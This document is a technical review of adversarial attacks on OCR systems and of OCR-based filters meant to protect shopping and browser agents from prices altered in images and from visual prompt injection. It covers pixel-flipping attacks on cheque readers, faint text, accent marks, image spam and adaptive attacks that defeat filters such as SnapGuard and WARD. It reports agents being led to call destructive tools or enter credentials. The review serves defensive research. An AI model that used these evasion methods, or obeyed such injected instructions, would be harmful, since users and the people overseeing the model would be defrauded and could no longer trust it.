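A check could run two or three dissimilar engines and approve a purchase only if they all read the same price and it is within the limit. This should work well against crude attacks such as stripes, which may make three engines misread the price but are unlikely to make them all read "$49". It protects less against errors the engines share, such as all three dropping a very faint last digit from "$499".

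Requiring all three engines to agree also causes more false alarms. If each engine misreads 1% of ordinary prices and the errors are independent, at least one engine will be wrong on about 3% of them. Accepting a two-to-one majority would avoid most of these false alarms, but an attacker would then have to fool only two engines.

A check could also pool the text regions found by CRAFT and DBNet. Under the lighter background pattern, it would then keep at least the 83% that DBNet still finds, but it would also produce many false regions for the recogniser and matcher to filter out. Using three recognisers with a single text detector would not help here, because all three depend on that detector to find the price.

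Several OCR engines would still share a similar weakness if one parser chose the final price from all their readings. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (2025) attacked models of this kind, which extract fields such as names and amounts from OCR output. Changes to the positions of text boxes, computed on one model, also reduced the accuracy of models that never receive the image.

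These benefits depend on the attacker targeting only one engine. Deng and colleagues computed their tile on CRAFT alone, and a natural next step would be to add DBNet's probabilities to the loss. Computing PriceBlind on two models helped it transfer, and the same approach might work on OCR engines. However, making several recognisers drop the same digit could require larger and more visible changes.

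The closest experiment to a joint attack on an OCR check tested *PP3D*, the web-page classifier mentioned earlier. The researchers altered the screenshot and its OCR text at the same time, but they edited the extracted text directly, so they did not have to find pixels that would make an OCR engine produce those edits. None of the studies described here computed one image to mislead both a shopping agent and an OCR engine, or to make several engines output the same false price.

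### Random preprocessing

A defender could also resize, shift or compress the image by a random amount before OCR, so that the attacker cannot prepare for one exact version. This would interfere with the search used on DeepSeek-OCR, because two probes might produce different text due to the random change rather than the pattern under test. An attacker could submit each probe several times and average the scores, but five repetitions would raise the number of queries from 2,100 to 10,500.

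Randomness gives less protection against an attacker who can practise on a local copy. The attacker can compute one perturbation that works on average over many random versions, which is called expectation over transformation. Kumar and colleagues note that such attacks reduced the accuracy of three earlier randomised defences to nearly 0%. The background pattern was trained with random resizing, and it also still worked when the page was shrunk or enlarged. Fixed filters are no more reliable. Shao and colleagues tried 15 of them on their perturbed characters, and none of the six classifiers they report exceeded about 18% accuracy with any filter.

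Random changes to an image may also cause errors in reading ordinary text. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) tested 18 systems, including pipelines that combine an OCR engine with a language model, on degraded images of receipts, documents, tables and charts. Systems that were more accurate on clean images were not always more robust, and performance fell much more on tables and charts than on document-like pages. A designer would therefore need to test random resizing on real price labels and bills before using it.

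## Attacks on OCR in banks, cloud services and spam filters

The software that US banks use to read cheques deposited by phone is the closest existing parallel to an OCR check. One recogniser reads the amount written in digits, another reads the amount written in words, and the software flags the cheque if the amounts differ or either recogniser has low confidence. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020), Balkanski, Chase and colleagues licensed software from companies that supply most of the major US banks and tried to make both recognisers output the same wrong amount. They succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques.

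### Choosing which pixels to flip

Cheque software usually converts the image to pure black and white before recognition. This removes most small perturbations, as it did with OCRopus. Balkanski and colleagues attacked such software by flipping individual pixels between black and white.

The simplest version of their algorithm tests every pixel. Let F(x′)_y be the recogniser's confidence in the correct reading y for the current image x′. The gain from flipping pixel p is:

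gain(p) = F(x′)_y − F(x′ with p flipped)_y

If a flip lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.70, its gain is 0.20. The program flips the pixel with the largest gain and repeats the process until the recogniser outputs something else or the program reaches its limit on flipped pixels. On a price label of 60 by 20 pixels, each round would take 1,200 queries, and some flips would leave stray black dots on the white background.

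The full algorithm, SCAR, reduces both problems. It flips only pixels on the border between black and white, where the change looks like a slightly rough edge. It starts each round by testing the neighbours of the last flipped pixel and the pixels that had a large gain in the previous round, because useful pixels tend to lie close together and to stay useful. If any of these has a gain of at least 0.1, SCAR flips the one with the largest gain without testing the rest. The attack needs the recogniser's confidence scores but not its weights, which is still more information than the search on DeepSeek-OCR used, since that search had only the output text.

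Balkanski and colleagues also tried SCAR on Tesseract 4.1.1, using 100 printed four-letter words that the engine had read correctly. They counted an attack as successful only if Tesseract output a different English dictionary word. For about half of the words, flipping one pixel was enough. With more flips, SCAR changed 76 words, for example "race" to "rate". In 16 of those, Tesseract only dropped one letter, as when "show" became "how". The same kind of error would turn "$499" into "$49".

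Numbers may be easier to change than words, because any string of digits is a valid amount while most strings of letters are not words. The researchers' attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on a recogniser they had trained on handwritten amounts from a Uruguayan bank. They did not test printed digits. The printed words they tested were small and purely black on white. Browsers usually smooth the edges of characters with grey, so changing a single pixel may have less effect in a screenshot.

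### Two readings of one cheque

To fool the bank software, the attacker needs two successful attacks that end at the same amount. Balkanski and colleagues first ran SCAR on the digits and the words separately, to lower each recogniser's confidence in the true amount. They then chose as their target the wrong amount i with the largest value of

min(F_C(i), F_L(i))

where F_C is the confidence of the recogniser for digits and F_L that of the recogniser for words. Suppose the first now gives $901 a confidence of 0.40 and $701 a confidence of 0.30, while the second gives them 0.05 and 0.25. The minimum is 0.05 for $901 and 0.25 for $701, so the program chooses $701. It then attacks each recogniser again to raise its confidence in that amount.

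In one successful attack, both recognisers read a cheque for $401 as $701, with at least 80% confidence. The attack succeeded on 17.1% of the cheques, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 11% to 25%. In roughly three quarters of the successes, both recognisers had at least 50% confidence in the wrong amount. A bank that rejected any reading below 50% confidence would still have accepted about 13% of the attacked cheques. In these high-confidence cases, the attack flipped an average of 12 pixels in the digits and 15 in the words, on images about 1,000 pixels wide.

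The second reading probably made the attack harder, as Balkanski and colleagues argue. But they do not report how often they could fool one of the bank's recognisers alone, so some of the gap between 17% and the near-100% rate on their own recogniser may come from better commercial software rather than from comparing two amounts. Still, the result shows that two separate recognisers can return the same wrong number even when they read different marks on the paper.

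The person who writes a cheque controls both amounts on it, and a dishonest page owner similarly controls both the product photo and the price label. The owner could alter the photo to mislead the agent and the label to mislead the OCR engine. Making both the agent and the engine misread the label may be harder than altering two separate areas of a cheque, because all the changes have to fit into the same few pixels.

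SCAR accepted any wrong amount that both recognisers rated as plausible, and all the published examples raised the amount ($401 to $701, $562 to $862, $72 to $92 and $2 to $3). A higher amount benefits someone depositing a cheque, but an attack on an OCR check has to produce a reading below the user's limit, so its success rate could be lower than 17%. Printed prices also vary less than handwriting, but it is unclear whether that helps the attacker or the defender.

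The high-confidence attacks took about 10,400 queries per cheque on average. Balkanski and colleagues could make that many because they had licensed the software, which returned confidence scores. A criminal using a bank's app probably wouldn't see those scores, but anyone could run SCAR on a local copy of Tesseract.

The researchers point out that a fraudster would not need to print the altered cheque, because it is easy on Android to replace the camera's input with an image file. They did not deposit any cheques, so the experiment does not show whether a bank's later fraud controls would have stopped the payment. The suppliers may also have changed their recognisers in the six years since.

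### Faint text that people miss

Borkar and Chen (2021), in *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples*, tested a much simpler method on Google Cloud Vision, an online service that includes OCR. They wrote a phrase such as "Hello World" on one area of a photo in almost the same colour as that area. They then adjusted the text's size and colour until the service could read it but a person looking briefly could not. On one white background, the text had a font size of 11 pixels and colour values of 245, compared with the background's 255. This difference of ten is only slightly more than the eight that PriceBlind allows.

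Of the 40 images, 90% met both conditions. Borkar and Chen used the service to adjust the text, so faint text written without such testing would probably work less often. They also do not say how many people looked at the images, or for how long, so the result for human viewers is weak. But anyone with an image editor can use the method, even without knowledge of machine learning.

A page owner could print "$499" in black and "$49" beside it in near-white. A shopper would see one price, but the OCR engine would find two, and a loose matcher might pick the lower one. A more accurate engine might pick up fainter text. A faint dot after the 4 in "$499" might also make the engine read $4.99. Borkar and Chen tested neither trick, and they mention cheque scanners only as a possible target.

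Turning the screenshot black and white before OCR would remove near-white text, since anything lighter than a chosen threshold becomes white. It would also remove prices that a shop deliberately prints in pale grey, and a fail-closed check would then block them. The check could instead stop whenever it finds a second, much fainter price.

Google can change Cloud Vision at any time, so the 90% rate may no longer hold. But the general weakness remained in 2025, when AgentTypo's hidden sentences still worked on multimodal models.

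### Accents that people ignore

The accents that Boucher and colleagues used against TrOCR make the engine misread text that people can still read as intended. The accents are combining marks, Unicode characters that attach to the character before them. The researchers also tested them on models published by Facebook, IBM and Google. They describe all of these as production models, but ran them on their own machines and did not attack any online service.

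In one test, the researchers rendered comments as images, had TrOCR read them, and passed the output to IBM's classifier for toxic comments. With up to five accent marks added per comment, the classifier's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 31.8%. Two marks were enough to push it below 50%, worse than guessing. The OCR step was meant to defend against invisible characters and look-alike letters, which a classifier can misinterpret when it receives the text directly. The OCR step didn't stop the accents because they change the image as well as the underlying text.

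In Boucher and colleagues' survey, between 93% and 98% of the 194 people whose answers they kept retyped the example sentences correctly without the accents. Most mistakes were similar words, such as "tube" for "tub". Readers can use the surrounding words to work out an unclear word, but they can't work out an unclear digit in a price from the other digits, so people might make more mistakes with accented prices.

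One available mark is a dot below the character. Under the 4 in "$499", it would sit close to where a decimal point goes, so an OCR engine might read $4.99 while a shopper took the dot for a speck. This is a guess, because the study did not include prices.

Boucher and colleagues recommend deleting combining marks from the text before drawing it, which fully stops this attack. A check that receives only a finished screenshot cannot do that. An agent that controls its own browser could delete the marks from the page before taking the screenshot, but this would damage words in languages that need the marks. Restricting the deletion to text containing digits would avoid most of that damage.

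### How spammers got past OCR

Criminals sent image spam to sell things, and they had to get it past filters in everyday use. Early spam filters classified emails by their words, so spammers moved the words into attached pictures. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, found images in 4% of about 21,000 spam emails they received between October 2004 and August 2005. The share was 25% between April and August 2006.

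Researchers responded by running OCR on the pictures and passing the output to a text classifier. In one setting, they tuned the filter to mislabel at most 1% of legitimate emails. It missed 36.9% of image spam when it used only the email's text, 25.3% when it also used the text from the pictures, and 19.0% when it used only the text from the pictures. None of the legitimate emails in the experiment had pictures attached, so the researchers could not measure false alarms on harmless images.

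They also ran the classifier on text typed out by hand from the pictures. The results were nearly the same, so OCR errors made little difference. A spam filter can lose several words and still recognise an advertisement from the rest. But one misread digit changes a price, so an engine that works well for spam filtering may not be reliable enough for an OCR check.

In 2006, Fumera and colleagues had not yet seen spammers distort the text in their images, but they expected it to happen. In December of that year, the security company Symantec found more spam designed to defeat OCR, according to Computerworld's *Spammers quick to "captcha" through use of images*. Image spam made up more than 45% of all spam around the middle of that month.

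Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, measured how well such distortion worked against SpamAssassin, a popular open-source filter. Its OCR plug-in searched pictures for words such as "stock" and added three points to an email's spam score if it found one. The filter labelled an email as spam when the total score exceeded five. The researchers made an image that the plug-in always caught, then applied three kinds of distortion common in real spam, keeping the text readable to people.

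At full strength, random colours in the letters and background reduced the plug-in's detection rate from 100% to zero, as did thin lines in the background colour that cut through the letters. The plug-in still caught about 66% of images in which letters were shifted up and down over coloured shapes. None of these methods used the engine's weights.

The plug-in recognised only about 25% of roughly 2,000 real spam emails with images. SpamAssassin's other rules had already caught most of that 25%, so adding OCR raised the filter's overall detection rate from 80.8% to 86.8%. Biggio and colleagues concluded that OCR was mainly useful against emails such as phishing messages, whose senders want them to look clean and official. The operator of a fake shop also wants it to look legitimate, and so has a similar reason not to cover its prices with coloured noise.

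Image spam is strong evidence that attackers will defeat OCR when it is profitable. But the spammers only had to make the text unreadable, because the SpamAssassin plug-in failed open on pictures it could not read, giving them no spam points. To beat a fail-closed price check, an attacker would have to make the OCR engine produce a specific wrong reading.

The detection rates are also dated. The main tests used gocr, a simple open-source engine, with plain keyword matching, and Biggio and colleagues expected more advanced OCR tools to perform better. But the basic weakness remains and isn't limited to gocr, since Salaun and colleagues' striped text defeated Tesseract in 2026.

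### What filters used instead of reading the text

Even when images were fully distorted and its OCR failed, SpamAssassin's best configuration caught between 75% and 90% of the spam by using the text of the email and online lists of known spam sources. Biggio and colleagues suggested also treating the distortion itself as a sign of spam. An OCR check could similarly stop a purchase if it finds broken strokes or unusual noise around a price, though heavy image compression might cause false alarms.

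In *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection*, Wang, Josephson and colleagues detected spam pictures without reading their text. Spammers sent each advertisement in thousands of slightly different versions, and ordinary filters caught some of them. The system compared new pictures with those known examples using three coarse summaries: the mix of colours, the broad pattern of light and dark, and the directions of edges. A new picture counted as a match if it was closer to a known spam picture than any of 100,000 ordinary photos were.

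The researchers tested three ways of combining the summaries on 1,071 spam images and 10 million photos from Flickr.

| Rule | Spam detected | Ordinary photos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three must match | 63.6% | 0 |
| A set number must match ("vote") | 88.9% | about 70 |
| Any one is enough | 96.1% | about 17,000 |

Voting across several OCR engines kept most of the detection rate and removed nearly all of the false alarms. But Flickr photos differ from the newsletters and screenshots that people also send by email, so there could have been more false alarms in real inboxes.

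The method would not work well against PriceBlind. A photo with a perturbation of 8/255 looks almost identical to the original, so coarse summaries would match both the altered photo and the honest one. Near-duplicate detection also needs many copies of the same attack, while a dishonest seller might need only one listing. The method might be more useful to a company that runs agents for many users and could look for a misleading banner or fake label repeated across many pages.

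Image spam declined soon after these filters appeared. According to Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007), it fell from a peak of nearly 52% of all spam in January 2007 to 14.5% in June. eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust* reported that it was down to 7% by September. In the same article, Symantec's Doug Bowers said that how long a spam technique lasts generally depends on how much effort spammers need to get around the filters.

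As image spam declined, spammers moved to PDFs, documents, spreadsheets and even audio files in the same year, according to Google's *1 billion messages not served* (2007). Image spam returned in December 2013, when IBM recorded large waves of it advertising medical products. If an OCR check stops perturbed photos from working, dishonest sellers may similarly turn to hidden fees or false displayed prices.

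Spammers also add harmless words to an email's code to make it look legitimate to filters, and use formatting to hide those words from the recipient. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (Betts, Biddle and colleagues, 2024) searched for this in about 1.2 million spam emails by comparing the text in each email's code with the text OCR found in the displayed version. The same comparison could reveal a price in a shop page's code that shoppers cannot see. However, it relies on OCR reading roughly the same text that people can see. If the engine can read a near-white "$49" that shoppers miss, the price would appear in both versions and the comparison would not flag it.

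## Experiments with OCR as a filter for instructions in images

Some defences for agents use OCR much as spam filters did to detect advertisements in pictures. They extract all the text from an image, then use a list of suspicious phrases, a classifier or the agent itself to check whether it contains an injected instruction. These defences address more than overspending, since an instruction in an image can also lead an agent to give away a password or download malware. Checking for such instructions is harder than checking a price, because ordinary code can establish that a correctly read "$499" is above a $50 limit, but reading a request to sign in correctly doesn't establish whether it came from the shop or a thief.

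### Why correct reading is not enough

*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels* (2026) describes prompt injection as an attack on a trust boundary. Messages from the developer and the user define the agent's task, while web pages and documents should only supply data. The wording of a notice is often not enough to determine which side of the boundary it belongs on. Cookie banners, login forms and security checks all contain instructions for visitors, and most are harmless.

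An attacker can exploit this by copying an ordinary notice. A filter that judges only the text will flag the copy exactly as often as the genuine notice. Suppose a share m of attacks use copied notices, and the filter catches all the others. If it flags a share F of genuine notices, the share of attacks it catches is

D = (1 − m) + m × F

If half of the attacks copy genuine notices (m = 0.5), the filter must flag 80% of genuine notices to catch 90% of attacks. If all of them do, it flags attacks and genuine notices at the same rate (D = F), which is no better than flagging at random. A more accurate OCR engine cannot change this. The filter needs other information, such as where a button leads or whether the proposed action fits the user's request.

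The filter and the agent may also read different words in the same picture. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on 300 images that each combine two texts, one in sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. People read both texts completely in 96% of the images. Even when the prompt explained that there were two texts, six commercial models read the outlined one in at least 94% of images and the shaded one in at most 1%. Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels removed the outlines, and the models then read the shaded text almost every time. The images all use one artificial style, but the results are a good reason to give the filter the same image as the agent, at the same size.

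### Passing the extracted text to the agent

Some designs give the agent the OCR text along with the image and leave the judgement to the agent. This could backfire, because models tend to obey typed instructions more readily than instructions in images. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found that vision-language models were between 2 and 300 times less likely to act on an instruction in an image than on the same instruction in text. The paper uses this as a defence by converting untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, whereas OCR converts images into text.

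*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested three OCR designs and some simpler defences on recent commercial models. In each of 100 tasks, the model received a scanned document and an ordinary question about it. The attacker could add one line of text to the document. An attack succeeded only if the model called a particular tool, such as one that deletes a code repository, with exactly the details the attacker had chosen.

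The attacker's software searched for a working line by rewriting it repeatedly in response to the model's answers, with up to 1,600 queries per task. On both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, lines from a library of earlier successes worked in 6% of tasks, and the full search succeeded in 47%. Pixel perturbations never succeeded, either with the method that Wu and colleagues had used on shopping agents or with a stronger version computed on three open models. Making an unknown model produce a long, exact output seems much harder than swaying its choice of product.

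The table gives the attack success rate under each defence.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Instruction to treat images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Instruction to use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Shrinking and re-enlarging the image | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Filtered OCR text | 38% | 19% | 46% |
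| Filtered OCR text and a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Unfiltered OCR text between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

For the filtered versions, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the text and left out anything it judged to be an injection. The agent received this filtered text together with the original image, which still contained the attacker's line, so even a perfect filter would not have removed the attack from the agent's input. This probably explains why filtered text on its own was a fairly weak defence.

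Much of the reduction appears to have come from the warnings. Telling the agent to ignore any instruction that appeared only in the image cut the attack success rate from 19% to 3% on Opus 4.7 and from 46% to 16% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Instructing the models to treat images as data, without any OCR, also reduced the rates, to 11% and 14%. With 100 tasks per model, the difference between the 11% on Opus 4.7 and the 6% for unfiltered OCR text could be due to chance.

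In the version with unfiltered text, warnings before and after the text told the agent not to trust it or follow instructions in it. Chen and colleagues did not test unfiltered text without these warnings, so the experiment can't show whether OCR text alone would have made the agents more obedient, as *Render Before Reading* suggests it might. The comparison also covers only attack success, and a defence that makes an agent distrust text could affect its answers to ordinary questions.

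No defence worked well on all three models. Chen and colleagues also optimised every image against the undefended model, so the rates of 21%, 6% and 5% are for an attacker who doesn't know that the agent will receive OCR text and warnings.

### Hiding or replacing the text

Other defences change the image. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of models in wearable devices, describes one in which OCR finds each piece of text and a language model scores from 0 to 1 how likely it is to be an adversarial instruction. The software then blurs the risky pieces before the main model receives the image. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tests a simpler version that covers all detected text with a plain colour, which removes the need to judge intent. A robot that picks up objects may not need any text, but a shopping agent would lose the product names,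 buttons and prices.

Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, replace text instead of hiding it. They tested misleading text in question answering, such as the name of a wrong colour written on a picture when the question is about the colour of a cloth. The OCR engine PaddleOCR locates the text, and the model that will answer the question selects the pieces that might influence its answer. QuISE then makes two copies of the image, replacing those pieces with different words that have nothing to do with the picture or the question. If y₀ is the model's answer for the original image, and y₁ and y₂ are its answers for the copies, the final answer is

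y₁ if y₁ = y₂, and otherwise y₀

The method does not need to detect whether an image contains an attack. In tests on four models, with 8,558 attacked images for each, it corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors caused by the attacks. It introduced errors into only 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that had been right despite the attack.

A smaller test suggests that replacement works because it takes away the text's misleading meaning. With misleading text in the picture, two models answered about 57% of questions correctly. Changing only the text's appearance, for example by mild blurring or rotation, raised this to 65%. Removing or changing the text's meaning raised it to 87%, close to the 89% for pictures without an attack.

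QuISE is much less useful when the answer is text in the image. If a user asks what a coffee machine costs, replacing the price removes the answer. The two copies will then probably produce different answers or none, and QuISE returns the original answer, whether or not an attack affected it. On harmless images where the model had to read text, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its normal score with QuISE, but only 40% when the researchers used one edited copy and skipped the comparison. They tested only fixed attacks, and none that tried to make an agent carry out a command.

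### SnapGuard

*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that checks screenshots without a large model. It runs Tesseract on the original screenshot and on a copy in which every pixel brighter than 240, on a scale from 0 to 255, is inverted. A white background of 255 becomes black while grey text of 235 is unchanged, so the difference between them grows from 20 to 235. This matters because some agents act on text that is hard to see. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro still followed the instructions in 77% of tasks at the lowest contrast, although GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 never did.

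SnapGuard searches the text from both versions for four kinds of phrase: prompts to click, requests for credentials, invitations to follow links, and orders that override the agent's task. A separate check ignores the text and measures how varied the image is. At each pixel it computes a gradient g, which is large where the brightness changes sharply. The complexity score is the variance of the gradient's size:

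φ = mean(|g|²) − [mean(|g|)]²

Busy web pages score higher than plain pages with a few hard edges. In the published examples, two harmless images each score about 17,000, while two attack images score 457 and 2,672. SnapGuard flags any image that scores below 4,450. Du and colleagues chose this threshold so that about 5% of harmless images would be flagged.

In a test on 2,185 images from eight attack settings and 948 harmless images, the SnapGuard filter on average caught 66% of the attacks and flagged 9% of the harmless images. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.75 out of 1. The filter caught over 80% of attacks that stated their instructions openly on a page or in an application, but only 13% of the screenshots with attacks from VisualWebArena-Adv, where the attacker perturbs a photo.

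When the researchers used GPT-4o instead of Tesseract to read the images, the F1 score rose only slightly, to 0.76. The method of judging the extracted text mattered more. Using the language model Llama-3-8B instead of the phrase list cut detection from 66% to 37% and doubled false alarms to 18%. The researchers also gave text from DeepSeek-OCR to five existing injection detectors, which caught between 0% and 29% of the attacks. Some of the attacks contain no words, so no text detector could have caught them all.

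False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. The false alarm rate for screenshots alone was 14%. If alarms on different screens were independent, a harmless shopping trip with ten screens would trigger at least one alarm 78% of the time (1 − 0.86¹⁰). Pages on one site look alike, so the alarms would probably cluster on certain sites. Attacks are also much rarer in practice than in the test. If one screenshot in 100 contains an attack, only about one alarm in 22 will be genuine. A price check has an advantage because it needs to run only before a purchase, while an instruction filter has to run on every screen.

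### Attackers who know the filter

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdaptiveVPI, a set of 360 web pages. Half are for browser agents, which receive a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, and half are for agents that receive only screenshots. Each page shows a pop-up over an image of a real site such as Amazon or Walmart. The pop-up looks like an ordinary notice, such as a login prompt or security check, and its button's harmful destination appears only in the page's code.

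The researchers counted an agent as compromised if it requested the attacker's file, typed something into the attacker's login page or granted a permission there before the defence raised an alarm. Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B. The fixed attack used the same six pop-ups against every defence. In the adaptive attack, a language model with a description of the defence, but not its weights, revised the page for up to ten rounds, using the defence's output as feedback. The researchers then tested the selected page in three new runs so that one lucky run during the search would not inflate the result.

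The table shows the compromise rates for some of the defences. DeAction uses a model to check each proposed action against the user's task. In-Context Defense gives the agent examples of how to reason about suspicious pages. WARD is a trained detector.

| Defence | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
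| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |

SnapGuard looked by far the best against the fixed attack but lost most of its advantage against the adaptive one. Nearly all of its alarms on the fixed pages came from the complexity check, partly because plain borders around the browser screenshots lowered their scores. The pop-ups were in clear print, and the attack did not include pixel perturbations that might have made Tesseract misread them, so the drop does not show that the attackers fooled SnapGuard's OCR. The adaptive attacker could change both the wording and some background settings, and the study does not separate their effects. The phrase list also missed most of the adapted pop-ups, even though they were easy to read.

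Results on VPI-Bench, an older fixed benchmark, give a very different impression. On its pop-ups, which state their harmful instructions openly, an undefended browser agent completed the attacker's goal in 35.1% of runs. SnapGuard, DeAction and WARD each reduced this to zero.

### A detector that passed its own adaptive test

The results for WARD are more surprising because its developers had already tested it against adaptive attacks. Cao, Chen and colleagues (*WARD*, 2026) trained a vision-language model on about 177,000 examples of harmless and attacked pages. The model receives the user's request, the screenshot and the page's HTML, and does not use a separate OCR engine. During training, another model repeatedly wrote attacks that got past WARD, and the developers used those attacks to improve it. In their own test with up to ten attempts per page, the attacker succeeded on at most 5.6%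 of pages in the final round. WARD's false alarm rate in ordinary web tasks was about 0.25%.

Yet the fixed AdaptiveVPI pop-ups, written without any knowledge of WARD, compromised the agents about as often as they did without a defence. The earlier test may have been too narrow, because Cao and colleagues used a validator that discarded any attack it did not classify as a valid malicious injection. This kept the training data clean, but it may also have removed ordinary-looking notices like those AdaptiveVPI uses. The attacker could adapt only within a range of attacks that the developers had already thought of.

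Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD on their own attack pages, which reduced the compromise rate to 0% for both agents. They also replaced the attack text in the pop-ups with legitimate notices and removed the harmful links. The original WARD flagged 1.1% of these harmless pop-ups. The retrained version flagged 38.9% of them for screenshot agents and 76.7% for browser agents, so it seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. This resembles the trade-off described earlier, in which a filter catches imitation notices only by stopping genuine ones.

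These false alarm rates are for pop-ups that resemble the attacks, and the rate across all web pages would be lower. The 0% result is also limited, because the comparison uses the original WARD's rates against the fixed pages, and Zhang and colleagues do not report a new adaptive search against the retrained version.

### What a fair test requires

The same thing had already happened with defences for text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its rules) in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

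Prompt Sandwiching, one of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against this kind of prompting as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search raised the rate above 95%. (Chen and colleagues use a similar name for the two warnings around the OCR text, but their method doesn't repeat the request.) Nasr and colleagues also tested four filters that look for malicious text. The search succeeded over 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. Many of the successful texts did not look harmful, and the researchers argue that the filters could not have flagged them without many more false alarms.

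Simple arithmetic explains part of the gap between fixed and adaptive results. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the possible wordings of an attack. If an attacker tries n of them independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This probability is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for 50. Feedback can speed up the search further, because the attacker can reuse whatever brought an earlier attempt close to success. A fixed test with one wording per task measures only the first attempt.

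A fair test of a static defence, meaning one that stays the same while attackers change, has to give the attacker several advantages. The attacker should know how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues found that automated attacks on MELON, a defence that relies on a hidden second run of the model, succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the method and 95% with it. The attacker should also have plenty of computing time, since a defence that can be broken in a day on rented processors offers little security against a determined criminal. Finally, the test should include human attackers as well as programs. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people collectively succeeded in all of a selected group of scenarios, compared with 69% for the automated search.

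An attack should count as successful only if it gets past the defence and makes the agent do the harmful thing in the same run. Zhang and colleagues checked this using page addresses, the agent's actions and the site's own records. This is safer than using another model as the judge, because Nasr and colleagues found that model judges can be fooled. The harmless pages in the test should look like attacks. In AdaptiveVPI, no detector raised an alarm in 60 runs per agent on clean pages and pages with cookie banners, but that result would have been a poor predictor of how the retrained WARD treats legitimate pop-ups.

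The search has to start again after each repair, and even then a low rate is not a guarantee. Zhang and colleagues note that their rates are not upper limits, because they allowed only ten rounds.

Most criminals can't see how a company's private agent responds to their attacks, but they can practise on a similar system. Zhang and colleagues took the pages that had worked on Qwen3-VL-8B and tried them on two other models protected by the same defences. The compromise rate stayed above 80% for every combination of model, agent type and defence. In Chen and colleagues' study, images optimised on Opus 4.7 worked in 20% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are lower but still high enough to matter to an attacker with many targets.

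Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of the attacks that an ordinary shopping agent meets. But a developer who relies on a filter for this purpose should not present its results against fixed attacks as evidence that it protects against an attacker who has studied the filter.

### How far this applies to price checks

Verify-then-Act's 12% attack success rate on shopping agents also came from a fixed attack. SnapGuard's rates under fixed attacks were not much higher, but they rose to about 80% when the attacker knew the filter. A price check would not necessarily fail as badly, but a low rate under a fixed attack is almost no guide to the rate under an adaptive one.

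One advantage of a price check over an instruction filter is that repeated attempts don't help the attacker, provided the check reads only the platform's price label. Attackers can word the same harmful request in countless ways, and each new wording gives the filter another chance to make a mistake. But if a marketplace seller uploads 50 versions of a product photo, the price check gets the same reading every time, so the 1 − 0.95ⁿ calculation doesn't apply to it.

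The advantage disappears for invoice suppliers and page owners, who can change the price label on every attempt. They can also search the many legitimate layouts of a deposit, a monthly payment and a total for one that the parser misinterprets. Like an instruction filter, the parser has to work out what text means.

A fair test of an OCR check would therefore need a separate search for attacks at each level of attacker control, from a single photo to the whole page. Each attacker should know the OCR engine, the crop, the parsing rules and what happens when the check finds no price. An attack should count as a success only when the agent completes a purchase above the limit. The harmless cases should include sale prices, instalments and pages with several products, where false alarms are most likely.

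If a search found no successful attack in 200 independent scenarios, the 95% upper confidence limit on the search's success rate would be about 3/200, or 1.5%. That limit would apply only to the search method tested, and a better method could succeed much more often.

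## Published designs that confirm a price without reading the screen

Software that receives a price as data doesn't need OCR, and a pixel perturbation cannot change the price it receives. The price can still be false or belong to the wrong product, and how easily that happens depends mostly on who supplies it.

### Other places to get the price

A web page's underlying structure usually contains the price as text. The page owner controls this structure, as does anyone whose scripts or advertisements can rewrite it. PriceBlind mostly failed against an agent that received only the structure, but the price in the structure can differ from the one displayed. For example, the structure might contain a "$49" that a style rule hides, while the visitor sees "$499" drawn as a picture. None of the studies described here measured how often the two prices differ on real shopping sites.

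A merchant can also send prices directly to the agent's operator. In its guide to selling through ChatGPT, the payment company Worldpay tells merchants to supply a product feed, a machine-readable list of their goods. A feed avoids the clutter of a page, but the merchant writes it, so its prices can be false or out of date.

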